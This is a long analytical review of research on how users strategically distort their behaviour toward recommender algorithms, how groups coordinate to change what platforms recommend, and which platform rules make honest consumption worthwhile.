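When calm listeners can steer the algorithm, they never have to refuse anything, because it never offers them the singer. The arrangement benefits even those who don't look ahead. But it relies on a commitment to refuse the singer, which such listeners would want to break if the algorithm made the offer. The algorithm must also know how they would respond to recommendations it doesn't make. A real platform would probably have to learn this by occasionally recommending random songs.

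### The critical horizon

Most groups with unusual tastes are too small to steer the opening recommendation. Their members hear the singer first and have to decide whether to refuse. If a calm listener refuses, they get nothing now and *r(b)* at every later step, which is worth *γ r(b)*/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is their own discount factor. If they accept, they get *r(a)* at every step, worth *r(a)*/(1 − γ). Refusing is better if γ is greater than *r(a)*/*r(b)*. In terms of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), the condition is

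*effective horizon > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)).*

With rewards of 1 for calm music and 0.8 for the singer, the threshold is 1/0.2, or five steps. A listener who looks ten steps ahead gets 9 by refusing and 8 by accepting. One who looks four steps ahead gets 3 by refusing and 3.2 by accepting. Refusing only some of the time is never best unless the listener is exactly at the threshold, because it delays the better music. If the first item is random instead of chosen by the algorithm, Shirali finds the same threshold for groups too small to steer.

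The formula comes from comparing both choices with a session of only calm music. A listener who refuses the singer loses *r(b)* once, and one who accepts loses *r(b)* − *r(a)* at every step. The threshold is the number of steps after which the repeated losses add up to the single one. The same formula applies to a perfectly patient listener who has a limited number of recommendations left in the session. With five left, refusing once and accepting every time both give a total of 4.

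Nine TikTok users told Haupt and colleagues that they avoided videos for fear of clogging their feed, and they seem to be making this kind of calculation. In Shirali's model they would have to repeat it in every session, because the algorithm starts each one with the same beliefs.

### What a short-sighted listener loses

Below the threshold, a calm listener accepts the singer every time. The algorithm therefore never learns that the listener differs from a fan, and it never plays anything else. Although the listener moves first, they behave exactly as an engagement-maximising platform would like.

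Shirali measures the damage by *regret*, the total undiscounted reward a user loses by not looking arbitrarily far ahead. The table sets the reward from calm music to 1 and compares two listeners over 100 steps.

| Reward from the singer | Horizon must exceed | Total if always accepting | Total if refusing once | Regret from accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 50 | 99 | 49 |
| 0.8 | 5 steps | 80 | 99 | 19 |
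| 0.9 | 10 steps | 90 | 99 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 95 | 99 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 99 | 99 | 0 |

Regret keeps growing for as long as the listener accepts the singer. With a reward of 0.8, it reaches 199 after 1,000 steps. A listener above the threshold gives up at most one item, so their regret does not keep growing.

Shirali concludes that users have constant regret if and only if their horizon is above the threshold. The "only if" part should be limited to groups too small to steer the algorithm, a condition the printed statement omits. A group large enough to steer gets calm music from the start, so even its most short-sighted members have no regret. The proof covers only groups too small to steer, and it mistakenly swaps the two kinds of content when describing what the algorithm goes on to recommend.

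The critical horizon grows without limit as the two rewards converge, and Shirali regards a long horizon as a substantial burden on the user. But the horizon is long only when the user has little to gain at each step. A listener who would have to look 100 steps ahead loses just 1% of their reward per step by not doing so. More generally, someone who looks ten steps ahead and still finds it better to accept loses at most 10% per step. These losses could add up over years of daily use, but the number of steps is a poor measure of harm unless one also considers how much the user loses at each step.

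In the numerical example, the platform gets ten songs per step from a short-sighted listener and five from one who has refused the singer. Unlike the strategic film viewers, a patient user here halves the engagement the platform gets, so it has little reason to make refusing easier. Shirali shows that even a small costly signal, such as an extra click, would reduce how far ahead users need to look.

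### A deliberate choice to start

Shirali presented the paper at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Nobody seems to have published a reply or an extension in 2026.

The least realistic assumption may be that the deliberate side fully controls whether to start. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that the signals recommenders learn from, including clicks, disproportionately reflect fast emotional reactions. If so, the impulsive side often makes the decision that Shirali assigns to the deliberate side. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also cautions against treating the two systems as sharply separate parts of the mind. Kleinberg and colleagues say they use the systems' names only because the names are evocative.

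In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) give every item an *enrichment*, its long-term value to the user, and a *temptation*, the instant gratification it offers. The user chooses the option with the highest weighted average of the two. Temptation therefore affects what people start as well as how long they continue. A listener could accept the singer even though they knew that refusing would leave them better off, so looking further ahead wouldn't help them. Anwar and colleagues point out that adding a tempting item to a feed can then make the user worse off, whereas in most models of recommendation the user could just ignore it.

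Shirali's assumption also limits which content can trap someone. If the deliberate side considers an hour of the singer worse than nothing, *r(a)* is negative, and even a myopic listener refuses. The model describes people who settle for content that is good but not the best. It can't represent someone who keeps opening videos they regret watching, the complaint that motivates much of the research on split preferences.

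### When one refusal isn't enough

Shirali's model has only two kinds of content, so an algorithm that learns what a user doesn't want also learns what they do want. On a real platform, a person who refuses one singer may get a different singer next, then a comedian, before the algorithm tries calm music. The model also leaves out the phase in which the algorithm learns how each type of user behaves. The algorithm has this information from the start and interprets each refusal perfectly.

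Suppose the algorithm switches only after *k* refusals in a row, and the listener gets nothing in the meantime. Refusing is then worthwhile only if γ^*k* > *r(a)*/*r(b)*. If *r(a)* is 0.8 and *r(b)* is 1, the necessary horizon rises from five steps for one refusal to about nine and a half for two and about 45 for ten. The basic formula can therefore greatly understate how far ahead the listener must look when the algorithm learns slowly.

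TikTok users seem to have to skip more than one video to change what they are shown. Kaplan and colleagues trained automated accounts to receive cooking videos, copied them, and had some of the copies skip every video within two seconds. Skipping reduced the share of cooking videos, but gradually. Over the next 200 videos, 16% of those shown to the skipping accounts were still about cooking, or roughly 32 videos each, compared with 30.5% for accounts that kept watching cooking videos.

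The effect of skipping didn't always last. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment five times for each of three topics and had some accounts start watching the topic again after skipping 200 videos. These accounts soon received significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping, in all five runs for cooking, four for fitness and two for sports betting. A person who gives in to the singer now and then might have to keep refusing the singer's songs to get calm music, whereas in Shirali's model one refusal is enough for the whole session.

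The accounts are an imperfect test of the model. They skipped everything, so TikTok had no new interest to replace cooking with. A real user who found something better to watch might shift their feed faster. The length of a step also varies between services. Refusing ten short videos takes less than half a minute, so a horizon of 45 steps may not require much patience on TikTok. On a service where each step is a film, even five steps could take weeks.

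## When users coordinate to change what everyone is shown

Shirali's calm listeners have to refuse the singer as a group, because what the algorithm recommends to each of them depends on what the others do. Most recommenders use other people's behaviour, so a user can also try to change what others are shown. Of the 100 people surveyed for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, 57 thought their actions affected other people's recommendations.

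### How one person's ratings fill in another's

*Collaborative filtering* predicts what a person will like from the behaviour of people with similar records. The table adapts an example from the same paper. Each "rating" sums up everything a user does with an item, such as watching, liking and commenting.

| | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ? |
| User 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
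| User 3 | 0 | 1 | ? | 2 |
| User 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

To fill the gaps, the platform looks for the fewest basic taste profiles that fit the known ratings. Users 2 and 4 differ, so it needs at least two. Two are enough if user 1 is a milder version of user 4 and user 3 is a copy of user 2. The missing ratings must then be 4 for user 1 and 1 for user 3.

Now suppose item D is user 4's guilty pleasure, and they skip it to keep it out of their feed. Their rating for D becomes 0, so the platform also predicts 0 for user 1 and doesn't offer them D, the item they would like best. A user who hides their tastes can therefore harm similar users who behave honestly.

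When one user tries something new, similar users benefit too, so they may prefer to let others do it. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) studies people who choose repeatedly between options of unknown quality. Under certain conditions, someone who can observe another person's exploration can keep their own total losses below a fixed limit, however long they continue choosing.

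### A niche novel and its allies

Campaigns on TikTok have asked people to engage with posts by Black creators and books by marginalised authors, because users believed the algorithm was suppressing them. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* models such a campaign. In the model, some majority users give high ratings to an item they don't care for, so that the platform will recommend it to the minority who do.

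The model replaces the gradual filling-in of the matrix with a single step. Any ratings matrix can be broken into separate patterns of taste, and a pattern's *singular value* measures how strongly it shows in the data. The platform keeps the patterns whose singular values are above a threshold, α, and drops the rest because learning them would take too many resources. It then recommends to each user the item with that user's highest estimated rating, breaking ties in favor of the most popular item.

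In an invented example, 100 readers rate a popular novel 1 and a niche novel 0, while another 16 do the opposite. When everyone likes only one book, the singular values are the square roots of the numbers of fans, here 10 and 4. If α is 5, the platform drops the niche pattern and estimates that the 16 readers like neither book. It recommends them the popular novel, which they value at 0.

The paper's first theorem generalises this. It applies when the majority and minority like entirely different items and α lies between the weakest majority pattern and the strongest minority one. If everyone is honest, all majority users get their favourite item and all minority users get something they don't want.

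Now let some fans of the popular novel rate the niche one 0.8.

| Fans who join | Smaller singular value | What the 16 niche readers get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | Popular novel |
| 10 | 4.65 | Popular novel |
| 20 | 5.04 | Niche novel |
| 40 | 5.24 | Niche novel |
| 70 | 4.59 | Popular novel |
| 100 | 3.06 | Popular novel |

The movement succeeds with any number of members from 19 to 56. The members still rate the popular novel higher, so the recommender keeps showing it to them, and nobody is worse off.

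With more than 56 members, the movement fails because the platform can no longer tell the two tastes apart. If all 100 fans join, everyone who likes the popular novel seems to like the niche one nearly as much, and a single pattern explains most of the data. Using only that pattern, the platform estimates that the 16 niche readers would rate the popular novel 0.50 and the niche one 0.44.

A movement also fails if its members support the niche novel too weakly. Singular values depend on squared ratings, so a rating of 0.4 adds only a quarter as much support as 0.8. In this example, members need to rate the novel at least about 0.69, however many of them there are, which means giving it more than two thirds of the attention they give their favourite.

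The niche readers might not need allies. If they engaged with their novel 26% more than they would like, its singular value would rise from 4 to 5.04. This is similar to the over-consumption in the cold-start game. It works only if the platform doesn't cap ratings at 1. The paper, however, assumes that minority users stay honest.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem gives conditions under which a movement is certain to work. It concerns a niche item whose fans like nothing else. The members' rating, η, must be lower than every majority user's rating of their own favourite, or members may start receiving the niche item themselves. The threshold must still be above the strongest minority pattern, and it must satisfy

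*α² < min(σ², η²N + s) − η√k V.*

Here *N* is the number of members, *s* is the sum of the squared ratings from the item's real fans, σ is the singular value of the weakest majority pattern, and *k* is the number of popular items. *V* is the largest total rating the members give any one popular item. If both conditions hold, the recommender shows the niche item to its fans and majority users keep their favourites. Minority users who like other niche items still get nothing they want.

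The last term penalises movements whose members all like the same thing. With only one popular novel, the penalty is always larger than the support that members add, so the theorem never applies to the example above, although movements of 19 to 56 people do work. If there were 25 popular novels with 100 fans each, one recruit from each group would be enough, because the right-hand side would be 16 + 16 − 4 = 28, above the 25 required. Only 1% of users would be taking part. Organisers should therefore recruit people with varied tastes.

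The paper also presents an algorithm for choosing η, which gives about 0.85 in the case with 25 novels. Organisers need to know the platform's threshold and several facts about everyone's tastes to use it. Another theorem allows for errors in these estimates, but in this case only up to a combined error of about 0.09. Miscounting the members by one exceeds that limit, though the movement would still succeed.

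An extension of the theorem covers minority users who also like some popular items, but its conditions are much stricter. In a catalogue of 100 items, every popular item must have a total rating more than 5,600 times that of any niche item. Real movements may well succeed without meeting these conditions, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

### Whether a platform should welcome such movements

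*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* argues that a platform doesn't need to redesign its system to prevent these movements, even though their members see them as protests. If the platform cares about how much users like their recommendations, its payoff in the two-novel example rises from 100 to 116. If it cares about engagement, measured as the sum of all ratings, its payoff rises from 116 to 132 when 20 people join.

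The first result is convincing within the model, because the movement gives the platform information it would otherwise drop. The second follows from the definition of engagement and has little to do with better recommendations. If all 100 fans joined, total engagement would rise to 196 while the niche readers still got the wrong book. Fake accounts would also raise total engagement. The model also assumes that time spent on the niche novel doesn't reduce time spent on anything else.

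### A test on Goodreads data

The paper tests a looser version of the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where readers record and review books. The researchers trained a small language model on the records of 85,238 users to predict which two of four young-adult books published in 2015 a user had added to their shelf. They then retrained it on altered records. For 80% of the users who had shelved one of the 30 most popular books, they replaced a less popular book on the user's shelf with a book by one of ten "target" authors. They also added one, three or seven earlier books by target authors to each of these users' histories.

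The researchers tested the models on users who really had shelved a target book. The choices were that book, another the user had shelved, and two by popular authors. The original model chose the target book in 47 of 149 cases, fewer than it would have by guessing. After the mildest alteration, it chose the target book in 145.

This is a very large effect, but the test included only people who wanted the target books. A model that had learned to recommend these books to everyone would have done just as well. In the general test on 21,310 users, the share of fully correct answers fell from 66.9% to between 64.0% and 65.1%. The paper emphasises a smaller fall, of at most 0.2 percentage points, in the share of answers with at least one correct book, but guessing would get at least one book right five times out of six. The researchers expected smaller movements to work too, but didn't test any.

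### Moving one song in a playlist

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans promoting a new song and found that much smaller groups succeeded. In *algorithmic collective action*, a group coordinates changes to its members' data to influence a learning algorithm. Each simulated fan added the song to one of their playlists. The researchers used a million Spotify playlists to train a recommender that the streaming service Deezer had deployed for all its customers.

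Where fans place the song in a playlist matters a great deal, because the recommender learns which songs tend to follow which others. One method puts the new song right after the rarest song in each playlist. Few other playlists contain the rare song, so a single edit can dominate what the recommender learns about which song follows it. *Amplification* is the share of test playlists for which the system recommends the song, divided by the share of training playlists that fans edited.

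| Playlists edited | Amplification, after the rarest song | Amplification, random position | Test playlists that get the song, after the rarest song |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 22.8 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 16.4 | 3.4 | 1.6% |
| 2,000 | 10.7 | 4.3 | 2.1% |

These averages vary considerably between runs. Always placing the song at the same early position had almost no effect. A second method, placing the song just before songs that are common in the group's own playlists, also works for groups with more than about 1,000 playlists. With 20,000 playlists, its amplification is about 10.

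Fans need to know which songs are rare, but they can estimate this from public information. A group with 1% of the playlists used stream counts from 2024 to estimate rarity in playlists made between 2010 and 2017, and it still got over 85% of the amplification it would have had with perfect information. A group with 0.1% of the playlists got about half.

The side effects were small. Even for groups with more than 3% of the playlists, the new song displaced a relevant one in fewer than 15% of its recommendations. The losses were spread over songs of all levels of popularity, and members' own recommendations did not get worse. But Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured how often the system recommended the song to random playlists, not whether listeners would like it, so a group promoting a bad song would have scored equally well. They also warn that popular artists, or one person who controls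 many playlists, could use the same methods.

### Who would join

Fans who add a song they love to a playlist give up very little, but readers in the Goodreads scenario have to spend time on books they don't want, and their own recommendations don't improve. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* concludes that a movement is worthwhile as long as its members care even slightly about the minority. That conclusion rests on comparing a successful movement with no movement, and it assumes that members lose nothing by joining. The paper doesn't examine whether each person would join, given what the others do.

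In the two-novel example, joining helps only when exactly 18 others have joined. With fewer, the movement fails anyway, and with 19 to 55 others it succeeds anyway. With 56 others, one more member makes it fail. Suppose joining takes a little effort. A group of exactly 19 can be stable, because each member knows that leaving would deprive all 16 niche readers of their book. In a group of 30, any one member could leave without harming the niche readers, so each has a reason to leave and rely on the others. A group with no members is also stable, since one person joining alone would achieve nothing.

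The usual model of free-riding has no such threshold. In *Diversity and Collective Action*, each contributor adds a benefit *b* to the group and gives up *c*. Contributing is good for the group when *b* exceeds *c*, but if *n* people share the benefit equally, the contributor gets back only *b/n*. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), a study of fans who coordinate to influence algorithms, describes the economist Mancur Olson's argument that larger groups have more trouble with free-riding and need organisers and incentives. Later researchers were more optimistic, according to *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), partly because a critical mass of early participants can draw in others.

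People's motives may also make free-riding less of a problem than these models suggest. Sixteen of the 20 survey respondents who had boosted content for others said they were promoting creators or other sources they liked or morally supported. They may enjoy taking part even if it changes nothing. The survey doesn't show how many had joined an organised movement.

Organisers may have to choose between a larger group and a better-coordinated one. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that movements are less successful when members follow instructions imperfectly, and suggests that for some systems, organisers should focus on coordinating a small group instead of expanding it. The playlist results are consistent with this: 200 well-placed songs achieved more than 1,000 placed at random.

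Several groups may also try to influence the same platform. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) shows that, for classifiers, their success depends on whether their goals are aligned as well as on their size. A group does better if its signal is rare in ordinary data and other groups seldom produce it by accident. Conflict between groups seems likely on social media. Of the 20 survey respondents who had avoided content to keep it from others, seven mentioned politics. The model of the niche novel covers only boosting, so it can't predict what happens when one group promotes a post and another tries to bury it.

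## Platform rules that make honest consumption the best choice

A platform can easily stop users from distorting their behaviour by ignoring what they do. Nobody gains by skipping a song they like if skips have no effect. But the platform then learns nothing about individual tastes, and many people will get recommendations they don't want. A useful standard therefore has to cover how good honest users' recommendations are, as well as whether users have a reason to be honest.

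### What counts as trustworthy

Cen and colleagues propose a standard of this kind for the game in which the platform never stops learning. They call an algorithm *κ-trustworthy* for a user (κ is the Greek letter kappa) if it meets two conditions:

- No strategy gives the user a higher long-run payoff than honest consumption.
- Honest consumption gives the user a long-run payoff of at least κ per recommendation.

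Both payoffs are net of effort and assume the worst belief that the platform might end up holding.

The no-gain condition, which economists call *strategy-proofness*, is too weak by itself. Cen and colleagues imagine a YouTube algorithm that recommends only videos everyone dislikes. Users get 0 by ignoring a video and lose 1 by watching it, so ignoring everything is honest and optimal. The algorithm is therefore strategy-proof, even though it's useless to its users and earns the platform nothing. Requiring κ to be above zero rules out this algorithm.

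Cen and colleagues compare the κ condition to *individual rationality*, the requirement that people do at least as well by taking part as by staying away. The term comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested people with private information. The comparison suggests setting κ no lower than what the user could get from another service or from using none.

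The platform with three user models fails the standard for the viewer who likes four horror films and one comedy, who gets a payoff of 0.5 per recommendation by being honest and 0.78 by ignoring the comedy. In principle, the platform could pass by making distortion harder. But the viewer has to ignore the comedy only once in 200 recommendations, so the effort of doing so would have to offset the gain from 56 films they like. Cen and colleagues prefer to reduce what users gain from distortion. Here, adding a model of someone who watches exactly those five films would raise the honest payoff to about 0.98, and the viewer would gain nothing by distorting their choices.

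The same platform is already trustworthy for someone who likes only horror, so trustworthiness depends on the user as well as the algorithm. The standard also does not distinguish between small and large incentives to distort. In the earlier example where each group liked 90% of its own type of video, the platform fails because a minority user could raise their payoff from 0.720 to 0.726 by over-consuming. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a weaker standard for people whose preferences train a language model. A method is *ε-strategyproof* if nobody can gain more than ε by misreporting, whatever the others report. The same allowance would make sense for recommenders.

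### Committing to a policy in advance

Haupt and colleagues propose several remedies for distortion during the cold start. Most are easy to test on the earlier example with majority, mainstream and minority videos, in which the minority is 45% of users and both groups like 90% of mainstream videos. If everyone is honest, minority users get a payoff of 2.22 and majority users get 2.30. In the other equilibrium, minority users avoid mainstream videos, and payoffs fall to 1.92 for the minority and 1.48 for the majority.

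The most general remedy is for the platform to commit to the policy that works best once users have responded to it. In this example, it could commit to recommending majority videos to anyone who has watched one and mainstream videos to everyone else. Minority users would then have no reason to avoid mainstream videos. But the platform would need to know users' tastes to choose this policy, and the avoidance hides them.

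A platform that lacks this knowledge might still do better by reacting less strongly to what users do. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a designer, such as a search engine, that wants to give each website a ranking *y* that matches its natural quality *η*. The designer sees only a measure *x* that the website can inflate:

*x = η + mβg* and *y = βx + a constant.*

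Here *β* is how strongly the designer reacts to the measure, *g* is how readily this website games it, and *m* is how easy the measure is to game in general. When the designer reacts more strongly, the measure becomes less informative because websites differ in how much they game it. If they all gamed it equally, the designer could subtract the effect.

Frankel and Kartik give illustrative values of *β* for three kinds of designer. The errors below follow from their formulas if gaming is unrelated to quality. A designer who ranked every website the same would have an error of 1.

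| Designer | β | β that the resulting data would justify | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores gaming | 1 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Re-estimates β until it stops changing | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| Commits in advance | 0.6 | about 0.75 | 0.27 |

The designer that commits to underusing its data does best, but most of the improvement comes from re-estimating, and commitment adds fairly little. The result depends on all the websites wanting a higher ranking. Viewers want different feeds, so the result carries over to recommenders only where a stronger reaction from the platform makes users distort their behavior more.

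### Giving a minority extra weight

A platform could also treat a minority as larger than it is, for instance by adding copies of minority users' records to its recommender's training data. The recommender would then attribute more of the ambiguous records to the minority. Haupt and colleagues show that, with two types of user, a group that distorts its consumption could use the extra weight to get better recommendations or to enjoy the cold start more. They acknowledge that the platform may misclassify more of the other users.

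The effect of the correction depends on its size. In the earlier example, members of a 30% minority like 90% of their own type of video and none of the majority's. If the platform treats the minority as 40% of users, nothing changes, because it still recommends majority videos to everyone with a blank record. If it treats the minority as 60%, it recommends minority videos to all of them. Minority users then get 1.92 instead of 0.73, while majority users drop from 1.92 to 0.73 and now have the reason to over-consume that the minority had before. The average payoff falls from 1.56 to 1.08.

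A slight correction can do better when the groups' tastes overlap. In another earlier example, a 20% minority liked 80% of one type of content and the majority liked 40% of it. The platform recommended that type only to people who had watched at least two such items and nothing of the majority's favourite type. If it treated the minority as 22% of users, one such item would be enough. An honest minority user would get 1.06 instead of 0.52, and an honest majority user 3.04 instead of 3.18, so the average would hardly change. But the correction would also give minority users a reason to exaggerate that they did not have before, because they could get 1.09 by watching everything of that type, including items they dislike.

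### Promising to ignore some content

Haupt and colleagues also suggest an "automatic incognito mode", in which the platform announces that it will ignore what people do with a certain type of content, so watching it doesn't change a user's recommendations.

If the platform ignores mainstream videos, minority users watch the 90% they like, since doing so no longer carries a risk. The platform learns that both groups enjoy these videos and can then safely recommend them to anyone it can't identify. Honest consumption is now the only equilibrium, which raises the minority's payoff from 1.92 to 2.22 and the majority's from 1.48 to 2.30.

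Haupt and colleagues warn that minority users may later miss some good recommendations if the platform ignores mainstream content. That doesn't happen in this example, because minority users like mainstream videos as much as their own. If they liked only 60% of mainstream videos, the avoidance equilibrium would still exist and give them the same 1.92. Ignoring mainstream videos would reduce that to 1.72, because minority users with blank records would be shown mainstream videos instead of their own. The majority would gain much more than the minority lost.

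A naive platform in the avoidance equilibrium would probably reject the idea even in the original example. It believes that minority users dislike mainstream videos, so it expects ignoring plays of those videos to only remove useful evidence. It calculates that the average payoff would fall from 1.68 to 1.66, but the payoff would actually rise to 2.27. The platform could discover its mistake by running a trial, because users have no reason to hide their real tastes when they choose whether to play ignored content. It could use those data to learn what each group likes without letting a person's plays affect their own recommendations.

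Such promises restrict the platform's choices, which can create new equilibria. An outcome may fail to be an equilibrium only because somebody would rather do something else, so forbidding that alternative can make the outcome an equilibrium. Haupt and colleagues' argument for such promises, that restricting the platform can't create new equilibria and therefore can't create bad ones, is thus false in general.

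*Changing the Game* (Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman, 2026) gives a simple example, though not one about recommenders. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. The only equilibrium is for both to defect. If a rule removes the option of defecting, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

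That new equilibrium is an improvement, but restricting a recommender can also create a worse one. Suppose the platform with the 30% minority promises to ignore minority videos. Among people with no majority video on record, majority users now outnumber minority users by about 52 to 30, so the platform recommends majority videos to everyone. Minority users get 0.30 instead of 0.73, and majority users gain nothing. Without the promise, this wouldn't be an equilibrium, because the platform would do better recommending minority videos to the people who watch them.

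A platform that can choose what to ignore and correctly predicts the result will at least never choose a promise that makes things worse, because it always has the option of ignoring nothing. But the naive platform above gets this prediction wrong, and even a platform with correct beliefs may not know which equilibrium its users will settle into when there are several.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) uses a stricter test that avoids guessing. The test is whether a change to a game is a *safe Pareto improvement*, meaning that it is certain to leave every player better off, given mild assumptions about how people play related games. One way to achieve this is "disarmament", a commitment not to take certain actions. Ignoring mainstream videos in the three-type example nearly passes the test, because the one remaining equilibrium is at least as good for both groups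 as either of the original two. Ignoring minority videos in the other example clearly fails it.

### Changing the cold start, or dropping personalisation

The platform can also change what it shows new users. Haupt and colleagues describe a trade-off between quality, meaning how much users like the early content, and informativeness, meaning how well that content separates one group of users from another. Users in every group like mainstream videos, so showing them does little to help the platform tell the groups apart.

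In the table, the share of mainstream videos in the cold start of the three-type example varies, and the remaining videos are split equally between majority and minority videos.

| Mainstream share | Minority, if honest | Majority, if honest | Minority, if it avoids mainstream | Majority, if minority avoids mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.12 | 2.23 | not an equilibrium | not an equilibrium |
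| 33% | 2.22 | 2.30 | 1.92 | 1.48 |
| 80% | 2.43 | 2.46 | 1.71 | 1.83 |

If everyone is honest, more mainstream videos are better for both groups. They make the cold start more enjoyable, and the platform loses little by identifying fewer majority users, who like mainstream videos nearly as much as their own. But the avoidance equilibrium remains. It disappears when only 10% of the videos are mainstream, because avoiding so few hardly changes anyone's record. The platform would then attribute blank records to the majority, so minority users would gain nothing by keeping their records blank. A cautious platform might accept slightly lower payoffs from honest consumption to rule out avoidance.

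Recommending mainstream videos to everyone also works well in this example, as the earlier calculation showed. But in the example with the 30% minority, no content appeals to both groups. Recommending majority videos to everyone would give minority users 0.30 in total, none of it from the later phase. Both platforms are strategy-proof, but each later recommendation is worth 0.9 to a minority user on one and 0 on the other, a difference that the κ condition captures.

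### Waiting before using the data

Waiting before using new data has no effect in Cen and colleagues' long-run model, but it can work on users who discount the future. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study a leader who learns about a follower with discount factor γ and uses each observation only after *D* rounds. If the follower's payoff in each round lies between 0 and 1, the most they can gain later by misleading the leader now is

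*γ^D + γ^(D+1) + γ^(D+2) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ).*

The follower will never give up more than this today, so a long enough delay makes them nearly honest.

For the Instagram user, a cat video is worth 3 today, but a cat-only feed would be worth 6 a day less than a mixed one. If they expect the change in their feed to be permanent, skipping the video is worthwhile as long as 6γ^D/(1 − γ) is above 3, where *D* is the delay in days before the feed changes. To make the user watch honestly, the platform has to delay the change by 29 days if γ is 0.9 and by 528 days if γ is 0.99.

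Delaying the recommender's response to what users watch works best on impatient users, who have the least reason to distort their consumption anyway. It also leaves honest users with an outdated feed, so someone who takes up snowboarding might have to wait a month for snowboarding videos.

The platform also learns more slowly. In Haghtalab and colleagues' simplest method, it runs *D* copies of its learning algorithm in turn, which can multiply its losses from learning by *D*. Updating in batches reduces these losses, and in several settings the delay then adds to them instead of multiplying them. *Learning to Lead* (2025) uses similar delays for an agent who both reports private information and acts on it.

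In *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examine what a leader can do when the follower is just as patient. A seller facing one patient buyer whose valuation never changes can't do better than charging the best fixed price every time, because any attempt to learn the valuation gives the buyer a reason to hide it. But the paper shows that pricing is unusual. In games with randomly drawn payoffs, the chance that the leader can profit from learning approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types grows.

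Honest behaviour should be easier to encourage in recommendation than in pricing, since the user often wants the platform to learn. Still, a platform with a good model of how users distort their behaviour can profit from learning even when they do so, and its profit therefore doesn't show that they are honest.

### Whether users would believe the promise

Albert and colleagues assume that the leader can commit. Without commitment, economists predict a *ratchet effect*, in which workers who expect a good month to raise next month's target produce less than they could. A listener who expects one play to change their feed for months is in a similar position. The platform's promise to ignore that play helps only if the listener believes it.

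Platforms have more incentive to break some promises than others. When Frankel and Kartik's designer commits to a *β* of 0.6, the best *β* for the data it receives is about 0.75, so it would gain by quietly reacting more strongly. In the three-type example, a platform that promises to ignore mainstream videos has no reason to break its promise later. The promise is meant to change what users expect, and once both groups watch mainstream videos equally, a mainstream play gives the platform no information about which group a user belongs to.

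Users who doubt a platform's promise may still act on it. In the avoidance equilibrium, a minority user who starts watching mainstream videos gains 0.30 immediately and risks an expected loss of 0.311 later, so they will watch if they think there's at least a 4% chance that the platform will keep its promise. Under the same policy, a more patient user who valued the later phase at 10 steps instead of 1.8 would have more to lose and would need to be about 83% sure.

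Sauerberg and Oesterheld focus on commitments that other players or an outside observer can check by watching what happens, so that courts or the threat of a bad reputation can enforce them. A promise to ignore certain plays is hard for one user to check, because a feed full of majority videos might have many causes. Auditors could check it more easily by copying an account, having one copy watch the supposedly ignored videos, and comparing the two feeds over many repetitions, much as Kaplan and colleagues did when they studied skipping on TikTok. This would test the promise only for those accounts at that time, and the platform could change its algorithm afterward.

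*Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) studies what users can learn from past recommendations and their results when a platform follows a binding policy in some cases and uses its discretion in others, and users can't tell which. It assumes, among other things, that the records are authentic and that the platform can't influence which cases they cover. A listener can often judge whether past recommendations were good, but that doesn't reveal whether the platform used a particular play from their listening history to choose them.

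Platforms may also benefit from being able to commit in advance. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (2026) models consumers who can check a recommended product at some cost. A recommender that can commit includes fewer bad products, and both it and its consumers do at least as well as without commitment. However, the model deals with bad products, and its consumers have no tastes to hide.

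### Truthful learning without payments

Boutilier and colleagues observed in 2023 that mechanism design had played at best a minor role in recommender design. It's hard to apply partly because the classic mechanisms for getting people to reveal what they want rely on payments, and a music service can't realistically charge listeners for each skip. Researchers have recently found several substitutes for payments, but mostly for problems in which people compete for something scarce.

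*Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) replaces payments with audits, which let a planner check, at a cost, whether someone's report was true. Nobody can check whether a listener liked a song the way an employer can check whether a department needed a machine. The paper also describes earlier work that assumes everyone's values come from the same distribution, so the planner can detect a false report by comparing it with other people's. That assumption would be a poor one for a recommender, whose purpose is to find out how people's tastes differ.

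Another substitute is artificial money. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) gives each participant a budget of credits to spend over many rounds. This discourages exaggeration because overstating a need today leaves fewer credits for later. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) presents a mechanism for sharing one resource over time in which a simple strategy is an equilibrium. Many earlier mechanisms of this kind required exact knowledge of how people's values were distributed, and a platform lacks such knowledge when its users hide their tastes. A streaming service could similarly limit likes, but it couldn't sensibly limit listening.

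*Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) comes closer to recommendation. It presents algorithms that let an online platform learn what a strategic user believes, even if the user tries to mislead it. Over *T* rounds, the platform's average loss compared with already knowing those beliefs shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *T*)²/*T*. This is easier than learning tastes in one respect, because the platform in this model already knows what the user wants and only has to learn what the user believes.

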